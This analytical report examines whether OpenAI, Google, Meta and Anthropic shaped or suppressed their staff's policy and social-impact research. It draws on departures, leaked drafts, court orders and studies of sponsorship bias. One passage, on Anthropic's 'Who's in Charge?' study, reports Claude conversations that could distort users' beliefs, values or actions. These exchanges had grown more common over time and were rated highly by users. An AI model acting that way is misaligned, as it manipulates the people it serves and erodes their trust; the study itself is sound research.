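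OpenAI also brings in academics, who work part-time on its team and lead their own research through its Economist in Residence programme. In June 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced an Economic Research Exchange, in which outside economists carry out projects using its tools and data. Its stated aim was to produce "credible, independent evidence" on how AI affects workers and firms. OpenAI said it would judge proposals partly on how well they fit the programme's priorities, and that projects would have review processes. It did not say in the announcement whether it could block publication of a finished paper. The exchange supports Friedlander's statement that economic research was expanding, but it neither supports nor answers Cunningham's concern about independence.

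### Rosie Campbell's farewell note

Rosie Campbell left OpenAI in late 2024, soon after Brundage. She had joined in mid-2021 to help set up safety policies for the service developers use to access OpenAI's models, and later moved to the Policy Research team, where she worked closely with Brundage. She published the message she had sent to colleagues, so her account is available in her own words.

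Campbell listed dangerous-capability evaluations, digital sentience (whether software could have feelings) and the governance of AI agents among her subjects. She thanked OpenAI for supporting what she called the "neglected, slightly weird kind of policy research" that becomes important if AI might transform the world. Her thanks, and a range of subjects that went beyond safe commercial topics, are good evidence that OpenAI gave policy researchers considerable freedom for at least part of her time there.

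She then wrote that she could no longer see a place for herself to continue this kind of work inside the company. She cited Brundage's departure and the end of the AGI Readiness team. She was also unsettled by changes over roughly the previous year and the loss of many people who had shaped the company's culture. She did not mention publication review, reviewers or a delayed paper in the note.

In her farewell message, she advised colleagues to "try to say true things even if they are inconvenient", to act with gravity and to take safety seriously. Because she was leaving, readers may suspect that people at OpenAI were avoiding inconvenient truths, but any conscientious researcher might equally give this advice in a farewell message. It is too ambiguous to count as an allegation of censorship.

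Campbell's note suggests another way a company can end a line of research. If OpenAI breaks up a team and offers its members no similar role, their papers stop even if no reviewer rejects one. Outsiders would see the papers stop in either case. Campbell did not accuse OpenAI of closing the team to stop its research, and companies reorganise for many reasons.

The work she and Brundage had been doing was public. Both co-wrote *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, which OpenAI released in December 2023. The paper proposed responsibilities for the companies that build and deploy AI agents. In February 2024, OpenAI staff and outside researchers published *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*. When he resigned, Brundage quoted its central argument that computing hardware is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable" and comes from a highly concentrated supply chain. Governments can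 therefore find out who has it, and deny it to some buyers, far more easily than they can control software or data. OpenAI had thus let its own employees explain how governments might regulate hardware that it needs in enormous amounts.

### The "levels of AI" paper

The closest thing to a named policy paper that OpenAI withheld is one that Brundage hoped would come out soon after he left. In July 2024, OpenAI showed its employees a five-step scale for progress towards AGI. The Decoder, citing a Bloomberg source, listed the steps as chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and systems that can do the work of an organisation. The source expected OpenAI to share the scale more widely soon. Brundage's team was still developing the framework when he resigned that October.

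By June 2025, an internal OpenAI paper on five levels of AGI was causing friction with Microsoft, OpenAI's largest partner, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI–Microsoft Rift Centers on AGI Trigger Clause*, which describes the paper as confidential. This was probably the paper Brundage meant, or a later version of it, although the article's summary does not mention him.

The friction came from a contract clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI was achieved (Willison, 2026). A scale with five levels makes it awkward to say that AGI arrives on a particular day. If OpenAI published a paper with such a scale, either company could quote it in a dispute over whether the clause applied, so lawyers on both sides would have had good reason to read it closely.

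The clause appeared to end on 27 April 2026, according to Willison. If the contract had been the only obstacle, OpenAI could have published the paper after that, but it does not seem to have done so. By then Brundage had been gone for eighteen months, his team no longer existed, and a framework from 2024 might have needed a lot of rewriting.

This case is more concrete than WIRED's report about the economists because there is a known document and a plausible commercial motive, but it falls short of proof. The public reports do not show whether anyone decided against publication, or who did. As far as is known, Brundage has not said publicly that reviewers blocked the document. It may have stalled because its authors left or because their colleagues disagreed about the definitions. The five levels had also leaked before Brundage resigned, so the public lost only the detailed argument and evidence.

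If the contract did delay the paper, it would be an odd kind of suppression, because the levels don't reflect badly on OpenAI's products or support a law the company opposed. Reviewers could have held the paper back purely because its definitions had financial consequences. That would fit Brundage's description of a company where people review outputs from many angles and can raise objections that have little to do with whether the research is right.

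### Helen Toner's paper

In October 2023 Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, published *Decoding Intentions* with colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The paper discussed costly signals, which are actions that show an organisation is serious because it would lose by taking them if it were bluffing. *Decoding Intentions* argued that Anthropic had sent such a signal by holding back its model Claude until another company had released something similar. This showed, according to the paper, that Anthropic was willing to avoid the frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT seemed to have encouraged.

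Press reports at the time said that Sam Altman criticised the paper and discussed removing Toner from the board. Axios (2023) called the paper one source of tension between Altman and the directors. They had also failed to agree on whom to add to the board. The directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned after employees revolted.

This episode is at best indirect evidence that OpenAI censors research, though people sometimes cite it as proof. Toner wrote the paper as an employee of a university research centre, and OpenAI had no right to review it. She published it with the criticism intact. Altman could also argue that a director has duties to the organisation she governs and that outsiders will give her criticism special weight. An employee on a policy team has a different role, and a manager who thought a director had been disloyal might not have objected to a staff paper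 on the same subject.

The episode shows that Altman cared about how published research portrayed OpenAI, and that he was willing to call someone's position into question over it. No researcher has said publicly that they changed or dropped a passage because of what happened to Toner, and it would take such an account to show that the episode made staff more careful.

### Counting the papers

The public record doesn't allow a reliable yearly count of OpenAI's policy papers, so it is unclear whether the number fell as the complaints began. OpenAI publishes research papers, company recommendations, system cards and blog posts in different places, and its staff also write with university researchers. The table lists some of the better-known publications but omits too many to show whether the total rose or fell.

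| Year | Publication | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | *GPTs are GPTs* | Research on how exposed jobs are to language models |
| 2023 | *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* | Staff proposals on responsibilities for AI agents |
| 2024 | *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* | Joint paper with outside researchers on regulating hardware |
| 2025 | *How People use ChatGPT* | Research based on usage |
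| 2025 | *Jobs in the Intelligence Age* | Company recommendations on work |
| 2025 | *AI progress and recommendations* | Company statement on progress and policy |
| 2026 | *The AI jobs transition framework* | Report on which jobs AI may affect |
| 2026 | *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* | Company policy ideas |

The list suggests a change in the kind of work. In some of the earlier papers, named researchers proposed ways to govern companies like OpenAI. The later ones are about the economy or give the company's own recommendations. A researcher who wanted to argue for a rule that OpenAI opposed could have done so more easily in the earlier kind of paper. But two or three papers a year are too few to establish a pattern, and a fuller list might weaken this one.

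Even an accurate count of papers would be hard to interpret, since the number could fall because the people who wrote them had left. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former employee who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, told Fortune (2024) in August that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on the safety of AGI were still there. He described those who left as "individually giving up" rather than leaving in a coordinated way. Most of them were not policy researchers, but the AGI Readiness team broke up two months later, which would have reduced the number of policy papers even if OpenAI had abolished publication review.

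OpenAI's research priorities could also have changed. It has hundreds of millions of users, a great deal of data on how they use its product, and a strong interest in studying that data. Managers might move staff from work on regulating future systems to work on the economics of present ones because that is where the new evidence is. This would affect what the public learns, but it is different from stopping a finished paper.

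Further evidence could help distinguish these explanations. If departures were the cause, the researchers who stayed should have kept publishing at about their usual rate. If priorities changed, papers should have shifted to new subjects and appeared promptly. If review was the problem, papers should have taken longer to appear after their data were collected, and former employees should have released similar work soon after they left. Papers take months to write, so some of those from 2024 reflect decisions made in 2023. OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing how many policy papers its staff submitted for review each year, how many it approved and how long approval took.

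A steady count would not clear the company either. Reviewers who removed one uncomfortable paragraph from every paper would leave the total unchanged.

### Why a blocked paper might not surface

The lack of a documented case is a reason to doubt any claim that OpenAI routinely vetoed its policy researchers, because the company has not been good at keeping secrets. Its exit agreements leaked, and so did the five levels, the contents of Cunningham's message and Kwon's reply. Dozens of unhappy people have left the company, and several have talked to reporters. If reviewers had regularly rejected finished policy papers outright, somebody would probably have named one by now.

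The lack of a leaked manuscript is a weaker reason to doubt the milder allegations, since declined topics and self-censorship leave no rejected manuscript to leak. Drafts do show where wording was softened, but a reporter may not consider a small wording change newsworthy, and the author may have come to accept it.

Anyone who had a draft would take a risk by sharing it. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had just dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly giving confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said they had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. At least some of that information reportedly concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, and nothing suggests that it included a policy paper.

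The dismissals came too late to explain why nobody leaked a draft in 2024 or 2025, but they will probably discourage leaks now. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, as saying that California law generally protects whistleblowers who go to the government or raise a concern inside their company, but not those who go to private organisations or the press. An economist who sent a reporter a rejected paper about job losses would therefore probably have little legal protection.

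Cunningham, or the unnamed colleague who left the same team, could give the subject of an affected study, the month they submitted it and the objection they received without handing over any documents, and perhaps without revealing any of OpenAI's data. Neither seems to have done so publicly. They may be bound by confidentiality, they may not want a fight with a former employer, or there may have been no single paper to point to. Until one of them does, the claim that OpenAI favoured good economic news rests on a few quoted words from Cunningham and on people whose names and positions readers do not know.

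## What happened to policy and social-impact research at other AI companies?

The evidence about Google and Meta is much stronger than the evidence about OpenAI. Reporters saw a draft of a Google paper and could compare it with the published text. A judge has read messages in which Meta researchers passed on their lawyers' advice to remove or block research. Anthropic's staff, by contrast, have published unflattering findings about its product, and nobody seems to have named a social or economic study that the company suppressed.

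### Google and the "Stochastic Parrots" paper

In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led a 12-person team at Google that studied the ethics of AI. That September Gebru and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, began writing "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper about the risks of large language models. According to Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, the paper reported no new experiments. It drew on earlier studies of the energy that training consumes and of biases in the huge collections of text that models learn from. It mentioned BERT, a Google model already used in the company's search engine, more than a dozen times.

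By Simonite's account, the paper passed internal review and the authors submitted it to a conference. In late November an executive, Megan Kacholia, told Gebru to retract it or remove her name and her Google colleagues' names. Gebru's manager then read her a list of objections from a document that Kacholia had told him not to send her. Gebru said, from memory and notes she made at the time, that the document criticized the paper for treating its topics "casually" and being too bleak. She wrote a six-page reply asking how to revise the paper.

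Gebru then offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and made its review of later papers more transparent. Otherwise, she said, she would leave after making arrangements for her team. She also wrote to an internal mailing list for women, accusing Google of silencing marginalised voices. Google ended her employment almost immediately. It says she resigned, and she says Google fired her.

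Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces Gebru's message to the mailing list and the email Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, later sent to staff. Dean wrote that the authors had shared the paper a day before the deadline, although Google required two weeks. He also said they had ignored research on more efficient models and on ways to reduce bias. Gebru wrote that she had sent the paper to more than 30 researchers. She said she had also told the public relations and policy staff about it before writing it, and had heard nothing from them in two months except requests for updates.

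Both accounts of the timing could be true, since a team can announce a project early and submit the finished draft late. Dean also acknowledged that the paper had been "approved for submission" before a wider group reviewed it. So both sides agree that someone at Google cleared the paper and that more senior people then reversed the decision.

Dean and Gebru disagree about why the paper was stopped. At a staff meeting in February 2021, Dean said it was a problem to cite environmental data "off by close to a factor of a hundred" while ignoring better figures. Gebru defended the citation. An error that large would matter, but a reviewer would normally ask for a correction, and the conference accepted the paper. Simonite reports that some staff thought Google was protecting a technology with commercial potential, while others thought rival teams inside the company resented the paper. Google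 said managers had withheld details of the feedback because they feared Gebru would spread it around the company. Simonite could not establish who decided to stop the paper.

Outsiders can read the paper Google objected to. MIT Technology Review (2020) obtained an early draft from Bender, and the authors put a version online in January 2021 without Google's name. Mitchell was listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Her lawyer said the company had ordered her to remove her name, according to Reuters' *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021). The document listing the objections is not public, so Gebru is the main source for its contents.

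### The "sensitive topics" review

Later that December, Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020) described a wider system of control. According to internal webpages, Google required researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before starting work on dozens of subjects, including China, the oil industry, religion, face analysis and bias in Google's own services. Three employees said the rule began in June 2020. Reuters could not determine whether Gebru's paper had gone through this review.

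Reuters also identified three papers that authors had changed after reviewers or managers intervened. The best evidence concerns a paper on recommendation systems, the software that chooses what users of services like YouTube see next. A senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that this did not mean hiding from "the real challenges". Someone read that correspondence to Reuters, which also saw a draft in which the authors raised "concerns" that these systems could promote disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation. In the published paper they wrote instead that the systems can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content". They also removed every reference to Google products.

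The authors made the paper more positive after a manager asked them to, but the comparison does not prove that the manager dictated each change.

Another of the papers showed that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. Nicholas Carlini, one of its authors, was vague about his complaints when he left Google DeepMind in 2025, but he had been much more specific in a February 2021 email to hundreds of colleagues, which Reuters saw. He wrote that company lawyers had made the authors change "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks", and had required them to delete references to Google technology and the finding that AI had leaked copyrighted content.

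Google denied that its lawyers were trying to control the paper's tone and said they had edited it thoroughly because they found legal terms used inaccurately. That could explain why they deleted "breach", which has a legal meaning, but it does not explain the change from "concerns" to "considerations".

The evidence about the last paper is weaker. A single source told Reuters that, at reviewers' request, the authors had softened a reference to Google Translate's mistakes.

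Dean said Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year. Three altered papers, only some of them in that field, are a small fraction of that output. Reporters would have learned only of cases someone was willing to disclose, so the true number could be higher. Mitchell and three other staff researchers told Reuters they believed Google was starting to interfere with crucial studies of potential harms.

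### What Google changed afterwards

Google's executives promised changes at the staff meeting in February 2021, according to a recording Reuters heard. Dean admitted that the sensitive topics review "is and was confusing" and asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director, to clarify the rules. Google was already testing a questionnaire to assess each project's risk and help scientists through the review. Executives said most papers would not need extra vetting.

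These changes made the review clearer but not necessarily less demanding. A Google source told Simonite that future projects on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers and product teams. None of the reported changes gave authors a right to know who had objected to their paper, which Gebru had asked for. Four years later, staff again complained of stricter vetting, this time at Google DeepMind.

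Most of the people who might have tested the new rules were gone. Google fired Margaret Mitchell in February 2021 for moving documents outside the company, which she said she had done to raise concerns about discrimination. Samy Bengio, who had managed Mitchell and Timnit Gebru, left for Apple.

### Meta's research on harm to users

The allegations against Meta go further than those against Google. Former staff say the company controlled what researchers could ask and keep, as well as what they wrote. *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (Sattizahn, 2025) reports that six current and former researchers made disclosures to Congress in September 2025. Sattizahn worked at Meta from 2018 to 2024 and led safety research on its virtual-reality headsets.

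He told senators that Meta tightened its controls after 2021, when a former employee, Frances Haugen, disclosed internal research on harm to teenagers. Researchers on sensitive subjects then had to show their plans, data and reports to a lawyer at every stage. In one of his studies, 44% of headset users reported harm in the previous three weeks, ranging from rudeness to sexual advances. He testified that Meta told him to present this as a problem for the whole industry. He said Meta then removed questions about psychological harm from his research because it thought the answers were too "risky" to know. He also said Meta demanded that he erase evidence from Germany that underage children using its headsets had received demands for sex acts and nude photos.

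Savage (2025), in *Statement of Cayce Savage*, gave a similar account. She led research on young people's safety in virtual reality at Meta, which she left in 2023. She said that a lawyer decided what she could study, and that she was told not to investigate what kinds of harm children were experiencing. She could not tell senators what share of children had been harmed, because Meta had not let her find out.

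Some of this comes from documents that the researchers gave to Congress. A letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, cites exhibits on a "Social Issues Protocol" (Office of Senator Blackburn, 2025). The protocol required extra advance review for research on subjects such as suicide, eating disorders and bullying, much like Google's review of sensitive topics.

Meta rejected the allegations. *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (2025) contains its replies and Sattizahn's answers to them. A spokesperson said the disclosures were "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative". Meta also said it had approved almost 180 studies on safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022, and that its lawyers never edited results. On the deleted material, it said privacy rules require companies to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent.

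Sattizahn replied that he had never claimed there was a total ban, and that he and the other whistleblowers had done many of the 180 studies. He said the researchers had not interviewed the child or collected identifying details, and that the mother had consented. If so, privacy law is a poor explanation for the deletion. Outsiders cannot check his account without knowing what the recordings and notes contained. The number of approved studies shows that Meta let a good deal of safety research go ahead, but it does not show whether lawyers shaped the findings.

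### What the courts have seen

Lawsuits have produced evidence that does not depend on the whistleblowers. When the District of Columbia sued Meta over the mental health of teenage users, Meta tried to withhold four documents as confidential legal advice. Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia read them and described messages between Meta researchers from late 2022 and 2023 in her October 2025 *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*. In two of the documents, researchers relayed advice to remove findings that showed Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use those findings. In another, they discussed lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health.

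This is strong evidence that the lawyers gave the advice, although the judge was reading the researchers' version of it. Meta did not dispute the messages' accuracy. But Williams found only probable cause to believe that Meta had acted on the advice, and she expressly left open whether it had. Meta told Bloomberg Law that the conversations were "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" and that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed" (*Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*, 2025).

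Williams ordered Meta to hand over the documents under the crime-fraud exception, by which legal advice that furthers serious misconduct loses its usual protection. But *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (Field, 2026) reported that a federal judge in California had refused to apply the exception to certain Meta documents about research on young users. In July 2026 the D.C. Court of Appeals declined to overturn Williams's order, finding no "clear and indisputable error" (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Case Updates*, 2026). These rulings concern which documents Meta must disclose and don't settle whether it distorted its research.

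Judges have also found ways to compare drafts while keeping legal advice secret. In June 2026 a federal magistrate ordered Meta to produce further versions of a slide deck that its lawyers had wanted changed, as Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026) reports. In August federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers considered whether Sattizahn could testify about lawyers' changes to his work. According to Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026), she regarded a lawyer's comments on ongoing research as business advice, which is not confidential. Even where the advice was confidential, she said, a witness could describe what an earlier version of a report had contained. But she doubted that Sattizahn's research on headsets was relevant to a case about Instagram and Facebook.

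The allegation that comes closest to suppression of a finished result concerns Project Mercury, a 2020 study by Meta and the survey company Nielsen of what happened when people stopped using Facebook and Instagram. *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (Horwitz, 2025) quotes internal documents cited by lawyers for American school districts. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. According to the filing, Meta called off further work and did not publish the results, saying internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted them. Staff reportedly told Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, that the findings were valid.

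Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed. That is possible, since participants knew they had left Facebook, and bad press could have led them to expect to feel better. Meta's explanation would be more convincing if the company had also rejected favourable results from studies with the same weakness. When Horwitz wrote, the underlying documents were not public, so readers had only the quotations the opposing lawyers had chosen.

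Internal research has since become very expensive for Meta. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that the company had misled consumers about safety and ordered it to pay $375 million, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). In August Meta agreed to pay a group of states up to $17 billion over ten years, subject to court approval, according to the California Attorney General. EPIC, a privacy organisation, says the states' case relied heavily on Meta's own research and communications.

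A cautious lawyer could conclude that the safest choice is to do no research. A senior Meta data analyst took a milder position before a Tennessee jury, saying that the company should not release its user research because people would misinterpret it (Law360, *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*). By contrast, the settlement with the states would set up an independent research foundation and give it data from users who consent, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

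### How far Meta's case applies to policy research

Meta's researchers resemble in-house policy researchers in some ways. They were employees studying the social effects of their employer's products, and their reviewers worried about what outsiders would do with bad news. AI companies increasingly face the same questions about their own products. The senators' letter mentions a December 2023 Meta survey that found parents wanted more controls on children's use of generative AI. A company that studied whether users become emotionally dependent on its chatbot would have much the same reason to worry about how outsiders would use bad findings.

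Policy research usually carries less legal risk, because an essay in favour of licensing AI developers does not prove that anyone was hurt. A company that wanted to stop such an essay would more likely be protecting its lobbying position.

Leaving also helps policy researchers more than social-impact researchers. Someone who wants to write about licensing can usually do so from public sources after resigning, but Savage could not have repeated her work without access to Meta's users and data. Policy researchers also generally write for the public and governments, while much of Meta's research was for colleagues who designed its products, so edits could mislead the people responsible for making those products safer.

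OpenAI's work on job losses falls between the two. It can draw on private usage data, but a forecast of unemployment is unlikely to make the company liable to any particular worker.

### Anthropic's research on jobs and users

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been unusually blunt about jobs. In May 2025 he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to 10–20%. Jason Kwon argued at OpenAI that a leading AI company has to take responsibility for outcomes, but Amodei, who runs a rival company, was evidently willing to announce a problem he had not solved.

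A chief executive's warning is weak evidence about publication review, because nobody below him can veto it. The company's research is better evidence. Since February 2025, Anthropic has published the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on the tasks people give Claude. Anthropic reported in the September 2025 edition that the share of conversations in which users handed over a whole task had risen from 27% to 39% in about eight months. A company that wanted to present AI purely as a helper for workers would have had a reason to leave out that increase.

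In March 2026, Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory published *Labor market impacts of AI*. The paper found no systematic rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI, but it found tentative signs that employers were hiring fewer young people in exposed occupations. These findings neither confirmed nor refuted Amodei's forecast, which was about later years. But researchers employed only to support his warnings would probably have written a more alarming paper.

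Critics argue that such warnings serve Anthropic's strategy by making its technology sound powerful. General warnings about AI can't show whether the critics are right, because they apply to competitors as much as to Anthropic. Unfavourable findings about Claude or its main uses are a harder test, and Anthropic has released some.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, published in January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested 52 software developers who were learning an unfamiliar programming tool. Those who used an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who coded by hand, and were not significantly faster. Coding is one of the main things customers pay Anthropic for. In *Who's in Charge?*, published the same month, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million Claude conversations for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, values or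 actions. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand, but potentially harmful exchanges had become more common over time, and users tended to rate them more highly.

These papers are decent evidence that Anthropic is willing to publish some unfavourable findings about its product. They are less damaging than Meta's internal findings, because the severe cases were rare and the coding experiment was about AI assistance in general. Publishing them may also have helped Anthropic's reputation for candour. It would be stronger evidence if Anthropic published a study showing that Claude was worse for users than competing products, or a paper arguing for a law that the company opposed.

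Sharma left in February 2026 with a public letter. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, and that people at the company constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. He did not mention the company blocking a paper. His complaint is about as general as Cunningham's at OpenAI, although Cunningham connected his to research.

Anthropic does not appear to have said who approves papers on social impacts or the economy, or how many it has rejected. The researchers now work under Jack Clark at the Anthropic Institute, so a co-founder is probably involved in difficult cases. The societal impacts team had nine people when The Verge profiled it in December 2025, and a team that size might settle disagreements informally. If the team grows, or if a finding threatens a large source of revenue, the company's past publications may be a poor guide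 to what it will publish.

### The cases compared

The allegations about OpenAI most resemble those about Google, where reviewers wanted a more favourable tone and authors could still publish a good deal. There is less evidence about OpenAI, perhaps partly because outsiders have seen fewer of its internal records. Google's staff showed reporters drafts and emails, and courts forced Meta to hand over documents, but neither seems to have happened with OpenAI's policy research.

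| Company | Work affected | Type of intervention | Strength of evidence | Company response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Research on AI and jobs | Alleged preference for favourable findings | Limited: a few words from a named researcher, plus anonymous sources | It has expanded its economic research |
| Google | "Stochastic Parrots" | Order to retract it or remove staff names | Strong on the order, disputed on the motive | The paper was late and below standard |
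| Google | Papers on recommendations and data leaks | Softer wording, product names removed | Strong: a draft and internal messages | On the data-leak paper, lawyers corrected legal terms |
| Google | Paper on translation | Softer account of product errors | Limited: one anonymous source | Declined to comment |
| Meta | Safety in virtual reality | Topics barred, reports edited, data allegedly deleted | Fairly strong: named witnesses and internal documents | Approved almost 180 studies; deletion followed privacy law |
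| Meta | Teenagers' mental health | Lawyers advised removing or blocking research | Strong on the advice, unproven on whether staff followed it | Routine legal advice; no findings destroyed |
| Meta | Project Mercury | Study stopped, results unpublished | Moderate: internal documents quoted by opponents | The method was flawed |
| Anthropic | Social and economic research | No specific case known | Some unfavourable findings published; rejections unknown | No specific allegation to answer |

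## Does company affiliation bias research, and do readers discount it?

The cases at Google and Meta concern particular papers, so they can't show how much company affiliation changes research on average. Several studies have examined this by comparing hundreds or thousands of papers. Other researchers have measured perceived bias by testing whether people trust a finding less when they know who paid for it. Brundage reported both actual and perceived bias in his own case, but either can occur without the other. Readers may believe a slanted paper because they don't know who funded it, or dismiss a sound paper because of its funding.

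Nobody seems to have run the most direct test for company bias in AI policy research. Judges would read work by company staff and by outsiders on the same questions, with the authors' names hidden, and rate how well each conclusion suited the company. Existing studies measure the results of medical research, which topics AI researchers choose, and how often other researchers cite their work.

### Sponsored research in medicine

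The best evidence on whether company ties affect research findings comes from medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review, combines 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). They were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, and their conclusions matched their results less often.

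Only four papers covered side effects, which was too little evidence to be useful. Compared with other studies, sponsored studies could have been anywhere from much less likely to almost three times as likely to report favourable results on harm.

The reviewers found no difference on most standard signs of weak methods, and sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping participants or researchers from knowing who receives which treatment. A careful reader of a single trial might therefore see nothing wrong with it. A company could still get better results by comparing its drug with a weak alternative, testing only drugs it expects to do well, or leaving disappointing trials unpublished. Only the last is selective publication. The reviewers found no difference in selective outcome reporting, in which authors drop some results from a study they publish, but whole studies could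 still have gone unpublished.

The pattern also appears in nutrition research. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) discusses an analysis of research on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. None of the 16 intervention studies funded solely by industry reported an unfavourable result, compared with seven of the 19 with mixed funding or no industry funding.

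Policy papers are perhaps more like medical review articles than drug trials, because their authors have to decide what a body of evidence implies. Cochrane compared reviews by authors with and without financial conflicts of interest, and found that those with conflicts were about twice as likely to reach conclusions that favoured the treatment. Two studies found no difference in the reviews' numerical results, but that is very little evidence. If AI policy works the same way, company affiliation would affect a paper's recommendations more than its data.

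The comparison with medicine has limits. A drug company nearly always wants its drug to work, so the favourable result is clear. An AI company's interest in a paper on licensing is much harder to identify, because a strict rule could cost the company money but also keep out competitors. In-house researchers may also face more pressure than the academics who run many sponsored trials, because they depend on their employer for a salary rather than on a sponsor for a grant.

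### Which topics companies study

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared research from five AI companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with research from six American universities. They used an OpenAI model to help pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from 9,439 papers on generative AI dated January 2020 to March 2025. They also searched all the titles and abstracts for words connected with high-risk uses and effects, such as "hospital", "misinformation" and "persuasion", and found them in about 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' papers.

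Strauss and colleagues concluded that companies severely neglect the risks of AI products already in use, but their counts by topic support a narrower conclusion. The table gives those counts and each topic's share of all the generative AI papers from the same group. The counts divide credit for joint papers between institutions.

| Topic | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
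| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) |
| Accuracy, including hallucinations | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
| Disclosure, auditing and standards | 7 (0.5%) | 15 (0.4%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 (0.3%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Copyright | 2 (0.1%) | 3 (0.1%) |

Most of the gap comes from medicine and misinformation. Without those two rows, the companies' share is about 3.5% and the universities' about 3.2%. Universities often have medical schools and hospitals, which would explain much of the difference in medicine. Companies published on accuracy at twice the universities' rate, even though hallucinations are embarrassing for companies that sell chatbots. But companies also have a commercial reason to fix hallucinations, so the higher rate doesn't prove that they are candid.

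The method may also miss some company work, because Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, where companies discuss risks such as persuasion. And companies devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability overall, 16% against 12%.

The study is more persuasive on changes over time. It describes a shift at OpenAI away from studying products in use, citing a 2022 paper on misuse by Brundage, Pamela Mishkin and others as an example of the earlier work. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and an "x-risk" ideology, meaning a preoccupation with AI causing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, but they did not test either explanation. The count would have the same gap whether a company blocked a finished study of addiction, never started one, or had researchers who found alignment more interesting.

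Similar evidence exists for research on social media, though it mostly concerns outside researchers rather than company staff. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of them, Meta, X, Google or Microsoft had employed, funded or collaborated with at least one author during the three to five years for which the journals require disclosure. Only 8% had an author who worked for a company at the time.

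Papers with company ties were unusually common in research on how users share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms behave. This fits the worry that companies steer attention from their products to their users. But research on mental health and political behaviour, where companies have just as much to fear, showed no such imbalance. The study could not establish whether funding changed what researchers studied or whether companies funded people who already had interests that suited them.

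### Citations measure attention

Company-funded AI papers tend to be cited more than other AI papers. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, analysed about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022. Papers that acknowledged industry funding had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with none.

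Two of the study's better-known figures are misleading. It reports that 12% of industry-funded papers had high impact, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded ones. These percentages match each group's h5-index divided by its number of papers. The index is the largest number *h* such that *h* of the group's papers have at least *h* citations each. It usually grows more slowly than the group, so dividing by group size inflates the result for small groups, and the industry-funded group was by far the smallest. The study also reports that the type of funding explains 13.3% of the variation in citations, but 0.133 is the correlation. The share explained is its square, or about 1.8%.

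The title's claim of "greater insularity" is also weak. Industry-funded papers cited one another more than other papers cited them, but this tendency to cite within the group was even stronger in the other two groups.

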